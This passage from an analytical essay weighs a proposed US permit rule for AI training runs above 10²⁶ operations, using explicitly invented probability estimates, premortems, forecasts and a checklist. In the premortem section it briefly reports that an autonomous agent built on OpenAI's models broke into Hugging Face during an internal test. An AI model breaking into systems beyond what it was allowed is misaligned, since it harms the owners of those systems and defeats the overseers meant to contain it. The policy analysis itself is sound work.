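**Enactment.** Laws with this threshold already exist, but none requires a permit. California, New York and Illinois adopted one between September 2025 and July 2026, and the European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. These laws mostly require developers to disclose information. In California, for example, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

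A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September 2026 comes closer to a permit rule. Companies would submit plans to a new federal department before developing advanced AI and would need its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has resisted more oversight.

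Most AI bills fail. A technology trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. In Utah, a bill with the 10²⁶ threshold passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Bills also change after they are introduced. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with the same threshold, would have blocked new state rules on audits and incident reports, but by November one of its two sponsors wanted stricter state laws to survive. A rule requiring permits could similarly become one requiring only reports.

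**Detection.** Most of the supporter's evidence comes from *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize). Most AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the best ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find undeclared sites, including satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections.

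However, finding a building does not reveal what its chips are doing. Peter Barnett accepts that methods for distinguishing training from ordinary use must advance beyond prototypes. Devices attached to the chips could keep records that a regulator can verify, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that they provide no information about data centres that lack them. Smuggled chips and better ways of spreading one training run over several sites would make detection even harder.

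The regulator would have few companies to monitor for compliance at first, because only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today. Analysts cited by Mondaq project about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Large developers have also obeyed orders that interrupted their business. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's statement that US export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that it restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an added incentive for developers to take part, which is to give the newest chips only to those who do.

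The opponent notes that publishing a safety framework takes little effort, while a permit office could refuse a training run that a company has planned for years. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Regulators can also be slow to act even when they suspect evasion, as export controls on AI chips show. Lau and colleagues describe an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspected of smuggling. The officials handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after lawyers for the chip maker Nvidia had contacted them, but did not restrict Megaspeed's access to American technology until November 2026. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

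Both analysts can cite the same study on the link between training computation and capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the best models, training computation explained 80% to 90% of the performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But the computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A limit on training computation might therefore hold back the most capable models, but other developers could later reach the same capability without exceeding the limit.

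How much later is uncertain. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A developer could therefore match today's results with a tenth of the computation after about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some efficiency gains appear mainly at large scale, so the limit itself might slow this decline.

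A model can also make up for less training by doing more work when it is used, such as trying many answers and choosing the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability might then need only 10²⁴ training operations instead of 10²⁶, but he offers this as an illustration and gives no measurement. He thinks thresholds can be useful for a first screening but are not enough alone, as does *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). None of this directly settles the link, because the test used by Mertens and colleagues does not measure whether a model is dangerous.

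**Use of the delay.** This link has the least evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that limits on large training runs may slow an international race and allow more focus on safety, but it calls the limits "imprecise". In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. They did not stop, so there is no record of how they would have used the time. The delay may also be short. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to delay development by more than a few months.

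### Where the two analysts disagree

The evidence leaves room for both of the following sets of invented estimates. Each figure assumes that the earlier links held.

| Link | Supporter | Opponent | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 9% |
| Detection | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.134 | 5% |
| Compliance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.693 | 28% |
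| Computation tracks capability | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.154 | 6% |
| Use of the delay | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.50 | 1.253 | 51% |
| All five | 0.157 | 0.013 | 11.7 | 2.457 | 100% |

The supporter gives the plan about a 16% chance of working and the opponent about 1%. The ratios at the five links multiply to give the overall ratio of 11.7, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into a sum:

ln(P₁ / P₂) = Σ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

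Here P₁ and P₂ are the two overall estimates, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the supporter's and the opponent's figures for link i. Dividing each logarithm by the total gives that link's share of the disagreement.

The supporter and the opponent should investigate the use of the delay first and compliance second. Even if they studied satellite images at length and fully agreed on detection, their overall estimates would still differ by a factor of 10. If the supporter accepted the opponent's figure for the last link, the factor would fall to 3.3. They could begin by looking at models that companies have held back and at what changed before release.

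They should also check that they are imagining the same rule. The supporter may assume that the permit office will require safety tests during the delay, while the opponent assumes that developers will use it to prepare their next model. If they write the tests into the rule, the opponent might raise her last figure from 0.2 to 0.5, which would cut the overall factor from 11.7 to 4.7. The tests might also make the rule harder to enact or obey, so both would have to re-estimate the earlier links.

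A large share shows where the supporter and the opponent disagree, which may not be where the plan is weakest. The supporter gives enactment his lowest figure, and the opponent's figure is close to his. Small probabilities can also produce a large share, because 0.02 and 0.01 differ by as much on this scale as 0.8 and 0.4.

### Past cases and the choice of threshold

When looking for earlier technology controls to compare with the plan, the supporter may think of the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The opponent may think of the export controls on AI chips. They can't estimate a success rate from one favourite case each, so they need a list of controls, chosen by a rule they set before looking up the outcomes.

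They also have to define success in advance, because the chip controls are hard to classify. In December 2025 the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell one type of advanced chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November it acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Someone could call this a failed control or a control the government was still repairing.

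In the earlier invented example, 3 of 20 attempts to control a digital technology succeeded, or 15%. Governments had already adopted all 20, so this rate should be compared with the analysts' estimates for the last four links only, which multiply to 31% for the supporter and 3.4% for the opponent. The opponent chose this comparison class herself, yet her estimate is less than a quarter of its success rate. She should explain why the permit rule is so much less likely to succeed than her own examples, or raise some of her figures. The supporter has to explain why his estimate is about twice the rate.

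The reversal test applies to the threshold. If the opponent objects to lowering it from 10²⁶ to the European figure of 10²⁵, the supporter can ask whether she would raise it to 10²⁷, and she can ask why he would stop at 10²⁵. Neither can rely much on the fact that three states chose 10²⁶, because an American executive order had already used that number in 2023 and Illinois modelled its law on California's.

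Keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ would also change the rule's effect over time. If the projections are right, it will cover many more models by 2030, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, models below the threshold will become more capable. The analysts therefore need a reason to keep the threshold, just as they would to change it. The European Commission can revise its threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), and an American rule could include a similar power.

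### Imagining failure and success

For the premortem, the supporter imagines that it is 2032 and the rule has failed. He might write that the legislature replaced permits with reports, that a new president stopped enforcing the law, or that the first serious accident involved a model below the threshold. The opponent imagines that the rule has worked. She might write that only a few companies needed watching and that customers refused to buy from developers without permits.

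A recent bill shows what this exercise might catch. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing, but the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anyone who had asked how the law might fail to prevent another such breach would probably have noticed this mismatch. The permit rule covers unreleased models if their training exceeds the threshold, but a permit requirement alone does not set rules for how developers test them.

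### Forecasts that would move both analysts

The two then look for events that would change both their minds about the links they disagree about most, and about one link that may change quickly.

| Question | Link | Effect of a "yes" on both estimates |
|---|---|---|
| If a company delays a leading model for at least two weeks during 2027, will it publish a safety test or repair made in that time within 90 days of the first such delay? | Use of the delay | Raises them |
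| By 31 March 2029, will published summaries of the first Illinois audits show that every audited developer followed its own safety framework? | Compliance | Raises them |
| By 31 December 2028, will a model trained with at most 10²⁵ operations match the best score achieved by 1 January 2027 on a test the two have chosen? | Computation tracks capability | Lowers them |

Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits will be weaker evidence about whether companies would comply with permits, because it is easier for a company to follow its own framework than to accept a regulator's refusal.

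For the first question, both analysts might agree that there is an 80% chance the company would publish such work if developers generally use delays well, and a 30% chance if they don't. The supporter should then forecast a 65% chance of a "yes" (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the opponent a 40% chance. A "yes" would raise the supporter's figure for the last link from 0.7 to 0.86 and the opponent's from 0.2 to 0.4. A "no" would lower the supporter's to 0.4 and the opponent's to 0.07. Either answer would move both figures in the same direction, although a "no" would increase the ratio between them.

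### What the calculation omits

The five-link product is the probability that the plan works completely, so it leaves out partial success. Suppose both analysts also see a 30% chance that the rule binds only the largest developers and cuts the risk by 10 percentage points. The supporter then expects an average reduction of 9.3 percentage points (0.157 × 40 + 0.3 × 10), and the opponent expects 3.5. Their estimates of the expected benefit differ by a factor of less than 3, compared with nearly 12 for the probability of complete success.

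A rule does little harm if the legislature rejects it, but once enacted it can burden research without reducing the risk. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article against the Sanders–Casar bill, warns that politics could influence a powerful regulator's decisions about which systems may proceed. The article is partisan, but the danger would exist under a regulator of any party. The supporter gives the rule a 31% chance of working if enacted, so on his figures it is worth having if failure would do less than 46% as much harm as success would do good. On the opponent's figures, the limit is 3.5%.

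The plan's links are not independent, because a single cause can strengthen or weaken several at once. For example, a frightening accident might make legislators act, regulators search harder and developers cooperate. Suppose such an accident has a 30% chance of happening, and each of the five links has a probability of 0.9 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. The average probability for each link is 0.48, and multiplying the five averages gives only 2.5%. But the plan's true chance is 18%, nearly all of it from the case in which the accident happens. Using the probability of each link given that the earlier links held would avoid this mistake.

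Failures can also reinforce one another. Peter Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and marks which ones cause or worsen others. Untracked chips, for instance, are a bigger problem once developers can spread training over many small sites.

The permit rule is worth less if another measure would reduce the same risk anyway. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build advanced AI, whatever the size of a particular training run. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated a draft law under which a judge could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would itself be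 subject to this law, which is a reason to check who could meet such a high standard of proof, and how quickly.

Governments could also monitor how people use models after training. Ansari assessed 20 ways of doing this and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, though none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The permit rule and these measures may support each other, because a regulator that knows where the chips are can use that information for several purposes.

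Waiting for more evidence may help the analysts estimate the links, but it may also weaken them. If chips spread during a two-year study and the supporter's figure for detection falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the plan's chance of working halves. Peter Barnett judges that five of the 15 developments he considers would be almost impossible to reverse and six would be difficult. He recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are.

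His argument supports some measures more strongly than others. He recommends starting now, at relatively small cost, to track chips and make developers report their systems' capabilities, and says these steps are not a halt. The opponent can also argue from irreversibility, because the country may not recover lost years of research.

### A checklist for either side

The same checks apply to a plan to speed AI up, such as federal preemption, in which a national law overrides the states' AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that counted the state bills, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends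 on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

| Check | Example for preemption |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the plan, its deadline and what counts as success. | Congress overrides state AI laws by the end of 2028, and adoption rises by a stated amount. |
| 2. List the links, each assuming that the earlier ones held. | Congress passes the law, courts uphold it, companies adopt AI faster as a result, and output and tax revenue rise. |
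| 3. Ask who gains from the conclusion and which parts readers must take on trust. | CCIA represents technology companies. Ask for the calculation behind the $561 billion. |
| 4. Find the best evidence against your own view of each link. | Supporters look for signs that state laws barely affect adoption, and opponents for signs that they slow it. |
| 5. Compare realistic versions of the plan and its best alternative. | Include a federal minimum standard that states may exceed. |
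| 6. Have both sides estimate every link, and investigate the largest logarithm first. | This may turn out to be whether state laws slow adoption at all. |
| 7. Choose past cases, and define success, before looking up the outcomes. | Use earlier federal laws that replaced state rules in other industries. |
| 8. Apply the reversal test to any adjustable quantity. | Someone who rejects a three-year freeze on state laws as too long says whether one year would be better, and why. |
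| 9. Have supporters explain an imagined failure and opponents an imagined success. | Adoption did not change because a shortage of electricity was holding it back. |
| 10. Agree on dated forecasts that would move both sides. | By the end of 2028, will adoption have grown faster in states with few AI laws than in similar states with many? |
| 11. Add partial success, harm, shared causes, other routes and the cost of waiting. | Count any accidents that the state laws would have prevented. |
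| 12. Publish the estimates, and say what finding would reverse your conclusion. | Name the smallest effect on adoption that would justify overriding the states. |
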